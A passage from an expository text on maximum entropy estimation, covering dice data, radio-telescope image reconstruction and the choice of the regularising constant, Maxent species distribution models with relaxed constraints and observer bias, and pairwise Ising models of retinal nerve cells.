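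Someone who cares only about predicting the next throw might add the other three constraints anyway. Together, these constraints would lower the fitted entropy by 0.000235 nats, more than the 0.00015 needed under the rule that each measured constraint should lower it by at least 1/N. The expected improvement is less than 0.0001 nats per throw, which hardly matters for a bet. The 1/N rule and the marginal likelihood can disagree without either being wrong, because the rule is a test of whether the extra constraints improve predictions, while the marginal likelihood is used to judge whether a model that includes them is more probable.

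### What twenty throws would have shown

Almost none of this would have been visible after only 20 throws. Chi-squared would have averaged about 5.3, compared with 5 for a fair die. The standard error of the average number of spots would have been 0.38, nearly four times the shift that Jaynes attributed to the hollowed spots. Threes and fours would have been the rarest opposite pair only about half the time, versus a third of the time for a fair die, so an analyst who used the throws to decide which axis was too long would often have chosen the wrong one.

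With only 20 throws, constraining even the right features would have made the estimate worse. At their true expected values, the axis constraint lowers the entropy by about 0.0050 nats and the spots constraint by another 0.0016. Measuring a constraint from N throws adds an error of about 1/(2N) nats, or 0.025 for 20 throws. The axis constraint therefore begins to help at about 100 throws and the spots constraint at about 320. The same two constraints succeed with 20,000 throws, so the bad result from 20 can't be blamed on wrong or insufficient constraints, which is how Porta Mana expects defenders of maximum entropy to explain bad results from short runs.

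Rau deals with small samples by fixing the features in advance and shrinking their multipliers towards zero, their value for a fair die. The data get a weight of N/(N + α), where N is the number of throws. If α is 380, the weight is 98 percent for Wolf's 20,000 throws and 5 percent for 20, so after 20 throws the estimate would still be close to a fair die. Physics would suggest that sixes were slightly too common, but measuring the cube would be a better way to find out by how much than relying on the throws.

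## Images from noisy telescope data: how closely to fit the measurements

Astronomers often have to reconstruct an image from limited data. The image may have a million pixels, while the measurements number only in the thousands, and each contains noise.

A radio interferometer is a group of linked dishes. Each pair of dishes measures one Fourier component of the sky's brightness, which is roughly how strongly the brightness follows parallel stripes of a particular width and direction. Pairs that are farther apart measure finer stripes. No interferometer has every possible pair, so many different images match the measurements equally well. Setting the missing components to zero gives one of these images, but with false ripples around bright sources.

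In *Image reconstruction from incomplete and noisy data* (1978), Gull and Daniell proposed using maximum entropy to choose the image. Their program was fast enough for large radio and X-ray images, and on radio data it showed details that astronomers knew existed but conventional analysis had missed. In *The Maximum Entropy Method* (1979), Gull and Daniell complained that the usual ways of removing ripples and noise, which they called "cleaners, polishers and kneaders", all depended on subjective judgement.

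### The entropy of an image

Let h_i be the brightness of pixel i, and let m_i be its brightness in a default image, which is what the astronomer would assume without any data. The default is often a uniform grey. Gull and Skilling (1999), in *Quantified Maximum Entropy*, the manual for their image reconstruction software, define the entropy of the image as

S = Σ [h_i − m_i − h_i log(h_i/m_i)].

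S is zero when the image equals the default and negative otherwise. If both have a total brightness of one, S is minus the KL divergence of the image from the default.

The measurements enter through a misfit. If the telescope's response to pixel i in measurement k is R_ki, an image with no noise would produce the values F_k = Σ_i R_ki h_i. The misfit between these and the actual data D_k, with standard errors σ_k, is

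χ² = Σ_k (D_k − F_k)²/σ_k².

The reconstructed image is the one that maximises αS − χ²/2, where α is a positive number that sets how much the entropy counts.

Entropy here measures how evenly brightness is spread over the pixels, whereas in the dice problems it measured how evenly probability was spread over the faces. Brightness is a physical quantity and need not add up to one. The probabilities in this problem belong to whole images. Each image has a prior density proportional to exp(αS), which has much the same form as Porta Mana's prior over dice, with α in place of L. For normally distributed noise, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−χ²/2), so maximising αS − χ²/2 finds the image with the largest product of prior and likelihood.

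In *Maximum entropy image reconstruction*, Skilling and Bryan (1984) give an interpretation closer to Jaynes's. Dividing each pixel's brightness by the total gives the probability that a photon from the source comes from that pixel. A maximum entropy image is then a noncommittal prediction of where the next photon will come from. But this interpretation doesn't determine how large α should be.

Setting the derivative of αS − χ²/2 to zero gives the familiar exponential form,

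h_i = m_i exp(Σ_k w_k R_ki), with w_k = (D_k − F_k)/(ασ_k²).

Each measurement has a multiplier w_k proportional to the mismatch between it and the image. The measurements therefore act as relaxed constraints. If the image matched a measurement exactly, that measurement's multiplier would be zero and it would have no effect on the image.

### From the default image to an exact fit

Gull and Skilling's smallest example has two pixels and two measurements:

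0.56h₁ + 0.83h₂ = 5.32 ± 0.48

0.83h₁ − 0.56h₂ = 4.24 ± 2.00

The default brightness is 1 for both pixels. Changing α moves the answer along a curve from the default to an exact fit:

| α | Brightness of the two pixels | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| infinite | 1.00, 1.00 | 71 |
| 10 | 1.93, 2.23 | 28 |
| 0.96 | 4.36, 3.00 | 2.0 |
| 0.148 | 5.96, 2.32 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 6.48, 2.04 | 0 |

As α falls, both pixels brighten by similar amounts at first, because the more precise measurement depends on a weighted sum of the two. Their brightnesses diverge only later, because the measurement that depends on a difference between them is less precise. Gull and Skilling write that, in general, structure with good evidence appears first and structure with weaker evidence follows.

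An exact fit treats the noisy measurement as if it had no error. If noise had lowered the 4.24 by one standard error, the exact fit would have been (4.83, 3.15), and if noise had raised it by the same amount, the fit would have been (8.14, 0.92). So ordinary noise could have made the first pixel anywhere from 1.5 to 9 times as bright as the second. In a large image, such errors look like real detail.

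Physicists face the same problem when they use maximum entropy to recover spectra from quantum Monte Carlo simulations, which use random sampling to calculate the behavior of many interacting particles. The simulation gives noisy values of a function of imaginary time, τ. At zero temperature, each frequency ω in the spectrum contributes to that function in proportion to exp(−ωτ). Suppose one spectrum has a single sharp line at ω = 1 and another has two lines at 0.9 and 1.1, each half as strong. The functions they produce never differ by more than 0.3 percent of their value at τ = 0. With errors of 1 percent, a fit that follows the noise can easily split one line into two.

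Even finding the maximum for a given α took some work. Gull and Daniell put a trial image into the right-hand side of the exponential formula, used the result as the next trial, and repeated. Skilling and Bryan report that this was often unstable, and the two-pixel example shows why. With α at 0.96, the first step from the default gives brightnesses of about 49,000 and 1.4 million, and the second reduces both almost to zero. Gull and Daniell therefore had to mix each new trial with the previous one, sometimes using so little of the new one that the program effectively stopped. Skilling and Bryan's algorithm limits the size of each step, allowing bright pixels to change more than faint ones, and it routinely handled images of a million pixels.

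### Stopping when χ² equals the number of data

Early users of the method lowered α until χ² fell to N, the number of measurements, because each measurement should differ from its true value by about one standard error. For the two-pixel example this gives (4.36, 3.00). Skilling and Bryan also allowed a looser limit, the largest χ² plausible at 99 percent confidence, which is about N + 3.29√N. For 1,000 measurements this is 1,104.

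Gull and Skilling came to reject the rule of setting χ² equal to N, the number of measurements, because it systematically underfits. For the true image, the misfit would consist only of noise, and χ² would average N. But a reconstruction is fitted to the data, including some of the noise, so it should match them better than the true image does. Jaynes had made a related mistake with Wolf's die by not subtracting the two multipliers he had fitted from the degrees of freedom.

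It is harder to know how much to subtract for an image. A million-pixel image has fewer than a million fitted numbers, because the entropy holds most pixels near values that the default and their neighbours in the data already imply. Gull and Skilling needed a way to count how many independent quantities the data had determined.

### Letting the data choose α

They found it by choosing the α with the highest marginal likelihood. Here the average runs over all images, weighted by the prior exp(αS). Near its peak, they approximate the posterior distribution as a normal distribution. Up to a constant, the log marginal likelihood is then

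αS − χ²/2 − ½ Σ log(1 + λ_j/α),

where S and χ² are the values for the reconstructed image. Each λ_j belongs to one independent pattern of brightness across the pixels, and measures how precisely the data determine its strength. The last term is the penalty for flexibility, as with Wolf's die, and it grows as α falls.

Small changes in the image have no first-order effect on αS − χ²/2, because the image already maximises it. Treating the λ_j as fixed, we can therefore set the derivative with respect to α to zero and get

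−2αS = G, where G = Σ λ_j/(λ_j + α).

A pattern with λ_j much larger than α adds almost one to G, and a pattern with λ_j much smaller than α adds almost nothing. Gull and Skilling call G the number of good measurements. In the two-pixel example, the rule gives an α of about 0.148 and an image of (5.96, 2.32). The λ_j are about 15.3 and 0.99, so the two patterns add 0.99 and 0.87, and G is 1.86. With the old rule, −2αS would be 8.4 while G would be only 1.4. The image would be much further from the default than we would expect under a prior with that α, so α is too large.

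The left-hand side is easier to interpret when the image is close to the default, because −2αS is then approximately

Σ (h_i − m_i)²/(m_i/α).

Under the prior, m_i/α is roughly the variance of pixel i, so this adds up the squared departures from the default, with each departure expressed in standard deviations. A well-measured pattern should contribute about one to the sum, while a badly measured one stays near the default and contributes nothing. MacKay, in *Hyperparameters*, compares the rule to estimating a variance by dividing the sum of squares by the number of well-determined quantities instead of the total number.

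MacKay was defending the rule against people who preferred to average over α first and then find the most probable answer. He imagined four widgets with measured values of 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8, each with a standard error of 1. Both methods shrink the values slightly towards zero, to about 2.8 and 2.5 in size. Learning that four more, unmeasured widgets exist shouldn't change our estimates for the first four. It doesn't if we choose α by marginal likelihood, because the unmeasured widgets add nothing to G. But if we average over α first, the most probable values for the measured widgets fall to 0.040 and 0.035 in size. The most probable values for the unmeasured widgets are zero, and in this method these zeros count as evidence that all the values are small. An image with many unmeasured components would have the same problem.

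With few measurements, the data determine α only loosely. MacKay's formula gives a standard error of about √(2/G) for log α, so α in the two-pixel example is uncertain by a factor of about 2.8 in either direction. Gull and Skilling nevertheless found that averaging the whole posterior distribution over α did not visibly change their plot of the distribution.

### A test with 64 pixels

Their manual also includes a simulation with a known true image of 64 pixels and 64 blurred measurements, whose noise has a standard deviation of 10. The program estimates both α and the noise level, and returns 10.4 for the noise. It finds that the data contain about 14 good measurements, and χ² for the reconstruction is about 50. When the noise level is also fitted, χ² and G, the number of good measurements, always add up to the number of data, so the old rule's target of χ² = 64 would have required G to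 be zero.

The program then estimates the total brightness of selected regions:

| Region | Estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Main peak, pixels 32–34 | 891 ± 37 | 920 |
| Second peak, pixels 48–50 | 187 ± 35 | 220 |
| Between the peaks, pixels 36–46 | 219 ± 42 | 220 |
| Left of the main peak, pixels 1–30 | 112 ± 53 | 0 |
| Pixel 43 alone | 0.01 ± 1.28 | 20 |

Gull and Skilling report estimates for eleven regions, nine of which are within two standard errors of the truth. The estimate for the fourth row is just outside that range, and the one for pixel 43 is wrong by more than fifteen standard errors. They blame the normal approximation, which works badly for a pixel whose estimated brightness is close to zero. These error bars may therefore mislead anyone looking for a gap between two sources. Gull and Skilling also warn against reading much into a successful simulation, since even a bizarre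 algorithm will reconstruct some image perfectly.

The errors are more trustworthy for regions than for single pixels. Splitting the same picture into N times as many pixels divides each pixel's brightness by N, but divides its standard error only by √N. With a hundred times as many pixels, the relative error of each is ten times as large, while the total over a fixed region remains well determined.

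### Bright pixels too faint, faint pixels too bright

In the two-pixel example, the new rule makes the bright pixel fainter and the faint pixel brighter than the exact fit does. This bias is general, and *Noise and Residuals*, a lecture from India's National Centre for Radio Astrophysics, explains how it arises when χ² is fixed. Real noise could push the residuals, the differences between the data and the image's predictions, in any direction. Maximising entropy always pushes them in the direction that makes the image flatter, so they are not random and contain some of the brightness that the peaks have lost.

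The paper *Maximum entropy image reconstruction-a practical non-information-theoretic approach* proposes fitting the noisy data exactly, which removes the bias but leaves all the noise in the image. The lecture instead recommends adding the residuals back to the finished image. This corrects most of the error in the components the telescope measured, but can't correct what the method inferred about the others.

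*Bias* (1996), part of a tutorial by the US National Radio Astronomy Observatory (NRAO), defends bias as acceptable when it reduces the variance, and adds that the bias is much smaller than the noise for pixels well above the noise level. I think this defence is good for bright sources but weaker for faint, extended ones, where an astronomer would most want the help of a prior.

### Neighbouring pixels

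When the default image is uniform, shuffling the reconstruction's pixels leaves the entropy S unchanged, so S takes no account of which pixels are next to each other. According to NRAO's *The Maximum Entropy Method (MEM)*, one consequence for interferometers is that if the only constraint is that χ² equals its expected value, the image fits the finest stripes too closely and the broadest ones, including the total brightness, very poorly. The overall χ² is right only because the two errors offset each other. Astronomers usually correct this by supplying the total brightness as a separate constraint.

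Gull and Skilling justify using entropy with an argument about kangaroos. If 30 percent of kangaroos are left-handed and we know nothing special about Queensland, our best estimate for Queensland is also 30 percent. They argue, much as Shore and Johnson had, that only maximizing entropy always preserves this kind of independence. But we usually know that neighbouring pixels in an image are not independent, because stars are blurred and gas clouds are smooth. Gull found the first reconstructions with the new rule for α visually disappointing.

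To fix this, he applied the entropy to a hidden image whose pixels really are independent before the data are considered, and blurred it to obtain the visible image. In the 64-pixel test, each visible pixel is half the hidden pixel at the same place plus a quarter of each neighbour. The astronomer has to choose the width of the blur, but can compare widths by their marginal likelihoods. Gull and Skilling write that without this step the analysis "would simply fall apart". That is a large concession, because the entropy formula then works only after the astronomer has described the correlations by other means.

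Other astronomers never accepted the deeper justification. NCRA's *MEM Images* reports that Högbom and Subrahmanya argued independently, as early as 1978, that entropy is just a penalty function that rewards good features in a map and punishes bad ones. The lecture also explains, following Ramesh Narayan, why this penalty often works. The image is the exponential of a sum of the stripe patterns that the telescope measured. If that sum contains a false ripple of 0.1 in either direction, the ripple changes the brightness by about 10 where the brightness is 100, but by only about 0.1, which is hardly visible, where it is 1.

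This keeps the dark background smooth and sharpens isolated peaks, which suits a field of stars. It works poorly for a planet, because the sharp edge produces ripples across the bright disc and maximum entropy makes them worse. Putting the planet's edge into the default image largely solves the problem, since the exponential then describes only the differences from that default.

### How much depends on the default

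The default can matter much more than this. If the two pixels in the earlier example both have a default brightness of 4 instead of 1, G is larger than −2αS for every finite α. The marginal likelihood therefore keeps rising as α increases, and the best α is infinite. The reconstruction is then the default itself, (4, 4), with no contrast between the pixels. With a default of 1, the same data gave (5.96, 2.32).

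The new answer has a χ² of 2.7, which is quite ordinary for two measurements, so there is no strong evidence that the pixels differ. But the formal error bars shrink to zero, as if we knew both brightnesses perfectly. Gull and Skilling say this zero means only that the data give no reason to depart from the default. Any uncertainty about the default has to be added separately, and they admit that users who were certain of the default would have little reason to run the program.

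Marginal likelihood can also help choose the default. In this example it favours 4 over 1 by a factor of nearly 20, under the same normal approximation. This is useful for comparing a few simple defaults, such as different levels of grey, but a more detailed default makes it easier to fit the noise twice. The NRAO tutorial suggests smoothing an earlier maximum entropy image to remove its fine detail, then using it as the default for the next run. That reduces the bias in the broad features, but if the earlier image came from the same measurements, the next run treats any error in its broad features as prior knowledge, and the error bars do not include that error.

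## Species maps from few sightings: loosening constraints to prevent overfitting

An ecologist mapping where a bird lives may have only a few dozen recorded sightings and has to judge from those same sightings how far to trust their averages, whereas an astronomer usually knows how noisy the telescope is. In *Maximum entropy modeling of species geographic distributions* (2006), Phillips, Anderson and Schapire applied maximum entropy to this task. More than a thousand published studies have since used their program, Maxent.

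The program divides a region into grid cells, which are the possible outcomes. The sightings are the sample, and the features are environmental variables such as temperature, rainfall and elevation, or functions of them. The resulting map gives each cell a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. A cell's probability is the chance that the next sighting comes from there, not the chance that the species lives there, so the map is mainly useful for comparing cells.

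Most of the records come from museums and herbaria. They show where someone found the species but not where someone looked and failed to find it, and many places have never been surveyed. Maximum entropy suits such records because it needs only the sightings.

With so few sightings, exact constraints can make the map overfit badly. One useful kind of feature equals 1 where a variable exceeds some threshold, such as 800 millimetres of rain a year, and 0 elsewhere. If we constrain this feature at every possible threshold, the map has to reproduce the sample's rainfall distribution exactly. Any cell whose rainfall differs from that of every sighting then gets zero probability, even if it has 801 millimetres and the bird was seen at 800 and 802.

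### Allowing a margin around each average

The remedy is to relax the constraints. The expected value of feature j only has to lie within some distance β_j of its sample average f̄_j:

|expected value of f_j − f̄_j| ≤ β_j.

Among all the distributions that satisfy these limits, we still choose the one with the greatest entropy. The solution has the usual exponential form, but its multipliers now maximise

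Σ_j λ_j f̄_j − log Z − Σ_j β_j |λ_j|,

which is the average log-likelihood minus a penalty on the size of the multipliers.

The two problems have the same solution, as the conditions for maximising the penalised likelihood show. Setting the derivative to zero makes the expected value equal the lower limit, f̄_j − β_j, if λ_j is positive, and the upper limit, f̄_j + β_j, if λ_j is negative. The penalty has a kink at zero, so the best λ_j is exactly zero whenever the expected value is already within the limits with λ_j = 0.

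Lagrange's method gives the same three cases for the relaxed constraints. A positive multiplier means the lower limit keeps the expected value from falling further, a negative one means the upper limit keeps it from rising further, and a multiplier of zero means neither limit affects it. Because the penalised likelihood is concave, these conditions are enough to identify its maximum.

The three-faced die with a sample average of 2.3 shows the effect of widening the limits:

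| β | Expected value | Probabilities of one, two and three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 0.195, 0.310, 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.238, 0.323, 0.438 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.285, 0.331, 0.385 |
| 0.3 or more | 2.0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |

At 0.3, the limits include the fair die, so the data no longer affect the result. Likewise, the program returns a uniform map if every β_j is at least as large as the difference between the corresponding sample average and the average over all cells. The choice of β_j can therefore lead to anything from overfitting to underfitting.

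### Charging for the distance instead

We could also let the expected values differ from the averages by any amount, but at a cost. With a quadratic cost, we maximise

H(p) − Σ_j (f̄_j − expected value of f_j)² / (2α).

The multipliers then maximise the average log-likelihood minus α Σ λ_j²/2, and setting the derivative to zero gives

f̄_j − expected value of f_j = αλ_j.

As with the telescope images, each multiplier is proportional to the mismatch.

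In Bayesian terms, the penalty comes from a Gaussian prior on the multipliers, centred on zero. A prior of this kind earlier pulled the six-faced die's expected value from 4.5 to 4.22. For N observations and a prior standard deviation s, α is 1/(Ns²).

Relaxed limits correspond in the same way to a Laplace prior, whose density is proportional to exp(−Nβ_j|λ_j|). This prior has a sharp peak at zero, so many multipliers end up exactly zero, whereas a Gaussian prior shrinks them all but rarely sets any to exactly zero.

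Language modellers met this problem before ecologists did, because they had features for thousands of words and word sequences, most of them rare. Stanley Chen and Ronald Rosenfeld compared ways of smoothing such models in 2000 and found that the Gaussian prior did at least as well as every other method they tried. Kazama and Tsujii introduced the limits in *Evaluation and Extension of Maximum Entropy Models with Inequality Constraints* (2003). In a longer study of sorting texts into categories, *Maximum Entropy Models with Inequality Constraints* (2005), they reported advantages over exact constraints, the Gaussian prior, and support vector machines, which were then among the best classifiers. They regarded the multipliers of zero as automatic feature selection.

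### A limit on the damage

Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, proved how much a model with relaxed constraints can lose, extending a result they had first published in *Performance Guarantees for Regularized Maximum Entropy Density Estimation* (2004). Suppose that every β_j is at least as large as the actual sampling error, the difference between f̄_j and the true expected value F_j. Then the fitted model's average log loss on new observations exceeds that of any rival in the same exponential family by at most

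2 Σ_j β_j |λ*_j|,

where the λ*_j are the rival's multipliers.

The result follows from comparing each model's loss on new observations with its loss on the sample. With multipliers λ_j, the two are

L(λ) = log Z − Σ_j λ_j F_j and L̂(λ) = log Z − Σ_j λ_j f̄_j.

They differ only in the averages, so the gap between them is never more than Σβ_j|λ_j|. If λ̂ stands for the fitted multipliers, then

L(λ̂) ≤ L̂(λ̂) + Σ_j β_j|λ̂_j| ≤ L̂(λ*) + Σ_j β_j|λ*_j| ≤ L(λ*) + 2 Σ_j β_j|λ*_j|.

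The outer steps use the gap, and the middle one holds because the fitted multipliers minimise the loss on the sample plus the penalty.

One rival is the uniform map, whose multipliers are all zero, which makes its allowance zero too. So if the β_j cover the sampling errors, the fitted map can't do worse than the uniform one. Exact constraints don't guarantee this, and in Allahverdyan and Martirosyan's simulations many estimates did worse than a uniform guess.

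To use the result, we need β_j that cover errors we can't see. For features between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that a sample average is off by more than β to 2 exp(−2Nβ²). With k features, the probability that any of them is off by more than β is at most k times this. Setting that to a small probability δ gives

β = √[log(2k/δ) / (2N)].

For 1,000 features and 95 percent confidence, β is about 0.23 with 100 sightings and 0.023 with 10,000. The number of features matters little because only its logarithm enters the formula. With a million features, β for 100 sightings would rise only to 0.30.

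These margins are very conservative. Suppose that one of the 1,000 features takes values spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the region, and that it alone matters to the bird, with a multiplier of 2. The most suitable cells are then 7.4 times as probable as the least suitable. The feature's true expected value is 0.657, compared with 0.5 for a uniform map, and knowing it would lower the loss by 0.15 nats. With 100 sightings, the average has a standard error of about 0.026, so the shift of 0.157 is about six standard errors. But the shift is smaller than the margin of 0.23, so the program will almost always underfit severely by returning a uniform map.

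With 10,000 sightings, the program finds the pattern. The guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.092 nats relative to the true model, but the actual loss from shrinking the expected value by 0.023 is about 0.004 nats. Guarantees that hold for every possible distribution are often this loose.

Dudík and colleagues also derived margins that account for how much each feature varies in the sample. Their guarantees also help in choosing between penalties. If only a few features matter and we keep adding irrelevant ones, the guarantee for the absolute-value penalty grows as the square root of log k, while the guarantee for a penalty on the multipliers' Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of their squares) can grow as the square root of k. They caution that the second penalty may do better in practice than its guarantee suggests.

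All these guarantees compare the fitted model with others that use the same features, which is why Hou and colleagues call them "to some extent, self-referencing". If the features are badly chosen, even the best of these models is a bad map, so a guarantee of coming close to it is of little use. Relaxing the constraints addresses only the estimation error in the loss, not the approximation error.

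### Twelve birds and 4,161 roadside routes

*A Maximum Entropy Approach to Species Distribution Modeling* (Phillips, Dudík and Schapire, 2004) reports the program's first large test, which used data from the North American Breeding Bird Survey. Observers in the survey drive fixed routes in the nesting season, stopping fifty times at half-mile intervals. At each stop, they spend three minutes recording every bird they see or hear within a quarter of a mile. For the test, a route counted as one sighting of a species if anyone had recorded the species there in any year. The twelve species chosen had between 78 and 2,773 sightings each.

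The researchers split each species' sightings in half at random, fitted the map to one half and tested it on the other, and repeated this ten times. They used seven environmental variables: elevation, the steepness and direction of slopes, yearly rainfall, the number of wet days, average temperature and the temperature range. Some models used only these variables. Others added their squares, then the products of pairs, for 35 features in all. The last kind used only thresholds, up to 58,064 for each variable.

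They compared the maps with those of GARP, a widely used program that uses a genetic algorithm to search for rules. For a fair comparison, they had every method mark an area of the same size as suitable, on average about a quarter of the region, and counted the held-out sightings that fell outside it. They also measured the AUC, the probability that a map ranks a random cell with a sighting above a random cell without one.

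| Method | Held-out sightings missed | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Variables only | 21.2% | 0.830 |
| Variables and squares | 6.3% | 0.914 |
| Variables, squares and products | 4.9% | 0.919 |
| Thresholds | 5.2% | 0.918 |
| GARP | 8.8% | 0.853 |

The AUC figures in the table are averages of the twelve species' individual results, and they differ slightly from the averages printed in the paper.

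The models that used only the variables underfit. With one multiplier for temperature, a cell's probability can only rise or fall steadily as temperature increases, but many birds do best at intermediate temperatures. Adding the square of temperature allows the probability to peak there. In the simulations with 60 outcomes, a second constraint of this kind made estimates from small samples much worse. Here, with relaxed constraints, the models with squares had a higher AUC than those without, even with the smallest samples, for every species except the Plumbeous Vireo.

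However, the AUC can hide overfitting because it depends only on the ranking of the cells. Lowering a cell's probability from one in a hundred thousand to one in a billion may not change its rank, but it makes the log loss much greater if a bird is found there. When Dudík and colleagues repeated the test with log loss for four of the species, the models with squares and products overfit heavily on the smallest samples for two, the Blue-headed Vireo and the Loggerhead Shrike.

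With plenty of data, the maps predict held-out sightings better than a uniform map does. The region has 58,065 cells, so a uniform map has a log loss of log 58,065, or 10.97 nats. On one split of the data, the model with 35 features, trained on about 800 sightings of the Yellow-throated Vireo, had a log loss of 9.33 on the held-out half. The typical held-out sighting was therefore in a cell to which the map gave about five times the uniform probability. For the Loggerhead Shrike, the loss was 10.04 and the factor was about 2.5.

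Under exact constraints, 35 features would have a nominal estimation error of 35/(2N) nats with N sightings. With ten sightings this is 1.75, more than the vireo's entire gain of 1.64, but with 800 it is only 0.02. This fits the finding that relaxing the constraints on these features matters less as sightings accumulate. Phillips and colleagues found that 50 to 100 sightings were enough for models with squares, with or without products, to produce maps close to the best those features could give. Products began to help at 30 to 40 sightings, whereas thresholds needed about 400 to overtake them.

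Maxent has also done well in other comparisons. Dudík and colleagues cite a 2006 study led by Jane Elith in which it was among the best of twelve methods on different data. Hernandez (2008) reports that it performed very well in earlier comparisons, even with small samples.

### How wide to make the margins

The margins in these tests were much narrower than the guarantee requires. The researchers set

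β_j = β₀ σ̃_j / √N,

where σ̃_j is the standard deviation of feature j in the sample. This makes β₀ the margin in standard errors, and leaves only one number to choose. They used 0.1 for the variables, squares and products, and 1.0 for thresholds.

A sampling error falls within a tenth of a standard error only about 8 percent of the time, and within one standard error about 68 percent of the time. With dozens or thousands of features, some errors will almost certainly exceed their margins. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly apply at either setting, so only tests can justify these values.

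Dudík and colleagues varied β₀ for samples of 10, 32, 100 and 316 sightings and measured the log loss on held-out sightings. For the model with thresholds, the best value was close to 1.0 for all four species, especially in the larger samples. For the model with products, the best value varied with species and sample size. They concluded that a β₀ above the default of 0.1 would have reduced the heavy overfitting on small samples. On large samples, a value below 0.1 would have somewhat improved the models that used only the variables.

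They justify their defaults with these curves, which come from the same held-out sightings they use to judge the maps. Because there are only two settings for all the species, this probably inflates the results very little. I worry more about an ecologist who accepts the defaults for a rare orchid with twelve records, and many users do keep them because they are unfamiliar with the method.

For the Yellow-throated Vireo, thresholds with a β₀ of 0.01 gave fitted curves full of narrow peaks, many of them around a single sighting. The model also included a complicated preference for slopes facing particular directions. With a β₀ of 1.0, the peaks disappeared and the direction of the slope made no difference, as in the model with squares.

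A flat curve doesn't prove that a variable is irrelevant. If two variables are identical across the region and only one affects the bird, the data can't distinguish their effects, and the program may give all the weight to the wrong one. The map of the region is equally good either way, but its predictions of where the bird will live in a future climate may be wrong if the two variables then differ.

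The rule for β_j also makes it hard to regard the penalty as a genuine prior. Under the corresponding Laplace prior, multipliers have a typical size of 1/(β₀ σ̃_j √N), so someone who plans to collect a hundred times as many sightings would have to believe beforehand that the multipliers are ten times smaller. The number of sightings can't affect what the bird prefers, but it does affect sampling error, so the penalty makes more sense as an allowance for that error.

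### Sightings cluster near roads

Everything so far assumes that the sightings are a random sample of the places where the species lives. But people tend to record birds and plants in places that are easy to reach, near towns, roads, rivers and airports. This biases the sample averages, and collecting more sightings in the same way doesn't remove the bias.

Suppose that half of a region's cells are near a road, that a bird is equally common in every cell, and that observers visit the cells near roads four times as often as the others. About 80 percent of the sightings will come from cells near roads, although only 50 percent of the birds live there. If being near a road is a feature, or if low elevation stands in for it, a β₀ of 1.0 gives a margin of 0.04 with 100 sightings and 0.004 with 10,000. The map then puts 76 percent of the birds near roads with 100 sightings and 79.6 percent with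 10,000, so more data moves it further from the true share.

Even the cautious margin of 0.23 would not be wide enough to include the true value. A margin of 0.3 would be, but using it for every feature would also erase real preferences, such as the shift of 0.157 in the earlier example. The β_j allow for random error, which shrinks as the sample grows, whereas the error here does not.

Testing on held-out sightings doesn't reveal the problem, because they have the same bias. On held-out sightings, a map that puts 80 percent of the birds near roads has a log loss 0.19 nats lower than a uniform map's. Measured against where the birds live, its loss is 0.22 nats higher than the uniform map's.

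This objection applies to the bird survey. All its routes follow roads, and with 4,161 routes for 58,065 cells, no more than about 7 percent of the cells can contain the start of one. Yet the AUC treats every cell without a sighting as a negative example, including those that no observer visited. The Red-eyed Vireo was on two thirds of the routes, so a map showing only where the routes are would probably have scored fairly well for it. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that their maps will be biased towards places and conditions that observers have sampled better. The later tests assume that the bias is not significant.

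To correct the bias, we need to know where people looked. If we know the survey effort in each cell, we can use it as the reference measure instead of a uniform one, then divide the result by the effort to get a map of the species. In the example, the effort alone puts 80 percent of the sightings near roads, so the constraint already holds, its multiplier is zero, and the final map is correctly uniform. Dudík and Schapire show in *Maximum Entropy Distribution Estimation with Generalized Regularization* that such information can also go into the penalty, which gives better guarantees.

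Without data on where observers searched, we can't tell from the sightings whether a bird prefers roadsides or observers do. A bird that prefers roadsides by four to one, in a region that observers cover evenly, would produce the same records as a bird with no preference in a region where observers favor roadsides by four to one.

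## Nerve cells firing together: which of thousands of correlations to keep

An ecologist may have a few dozen sightings and a few dozen features. Neuroscientists can observe nerve cells thousands of times a minute, but they have far more features to choose from. A hundred cells form 4,950 pairs, and the cells in any pair may tend to fire together or tend not to.

To apply maximum entropy, researchers divide a recording into short windows and write a 1 for each cell that fires in a window and a 0 for each cell that doesn't. The pattern of ones and zeros in a window is one outcome. Ten cells have 1,024 possible patterns, few enough to count how often each one occurs. A hundred cells have about 10³⁰, so any model of them has to rely on a small number of averages.

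### Ten cells from a salamander's retina

In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (2006), Schneidman, Berry and colleagues studied 40 cells from a salamander's retina as they responded to films of natural scenes. Most pairs were weakly correlated, with 90 percent of the correlation coefficients between −0.02 and 0.1. The cells still could not be treated as independent, because ten of the 40 fired within the same 20 milliseconds several times a minute, and independent cells would do so about once every three weeks.

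Their model fixes how often each cell fires and how often each pair fires in the same window, and then maximises entropy. If x_i is 1 when cell i fires and 0 otherwise, the solution is

p(x) = exp(Σ_i h_i x_i + Σ_{i<j} J_ij x_i x_j) / Z.

The h_i and J_ij are the multipliers. This distribution is the Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets. If the other cells don't change, cell j firing multiplies the odds that cell i fires by exp(J_ij). Many weak links can therefore have a strong combined effect. Suppose J_ij is 0.3 between an eleventh cell and each of ten others. One of the ten firing raises the eleventh cell's odds of firing by 35 percent, but all ten firing together raise them twentyfold.

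To measure the fit, let H₁ be the entropy of the model with independent cells, H₂ the entropy of the pairwise model, and H the entropy of the true distribution. The approximation error of each model is its own entropy minus H, so the share of the independent model's error that pairs remove is

(H₁ − H₂) / (H₁ − H).

In 250 groups of ten cells, this share was about 90 percent. The pairwise model needed 55 constraints, ten for single cells and 45 for pairs. Another model, in which each cell responds independently to the film at every moment, had about 10,000 adjustable parameters and did worse in 232 of the 250 groups.

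Overfitting can't explain this success. An hour of recording contains 180,000 windows, so 55 measured averages add an estimation error of only about 0.00015 nats if the windows are independent. The groups were also small enough for Schneidman and colleagues to estimate H directly from the patterns, which was reliable for up to 15 cells.

### Does success with ten cells extend to a hundred?

H₁ grows in proportion to the number of cells, N, but the difference H₁ − H grew roughly as N², because the number of pairs does. If both trends continued, the difference would equal H₁ at about 200 cells, so H would be zero and the cells would be stuck in a single pattern. Schneidman and colleagues didn't expect H to actually reach zero, but they concluded that groups of about 200 cells must be very strongly ordered.

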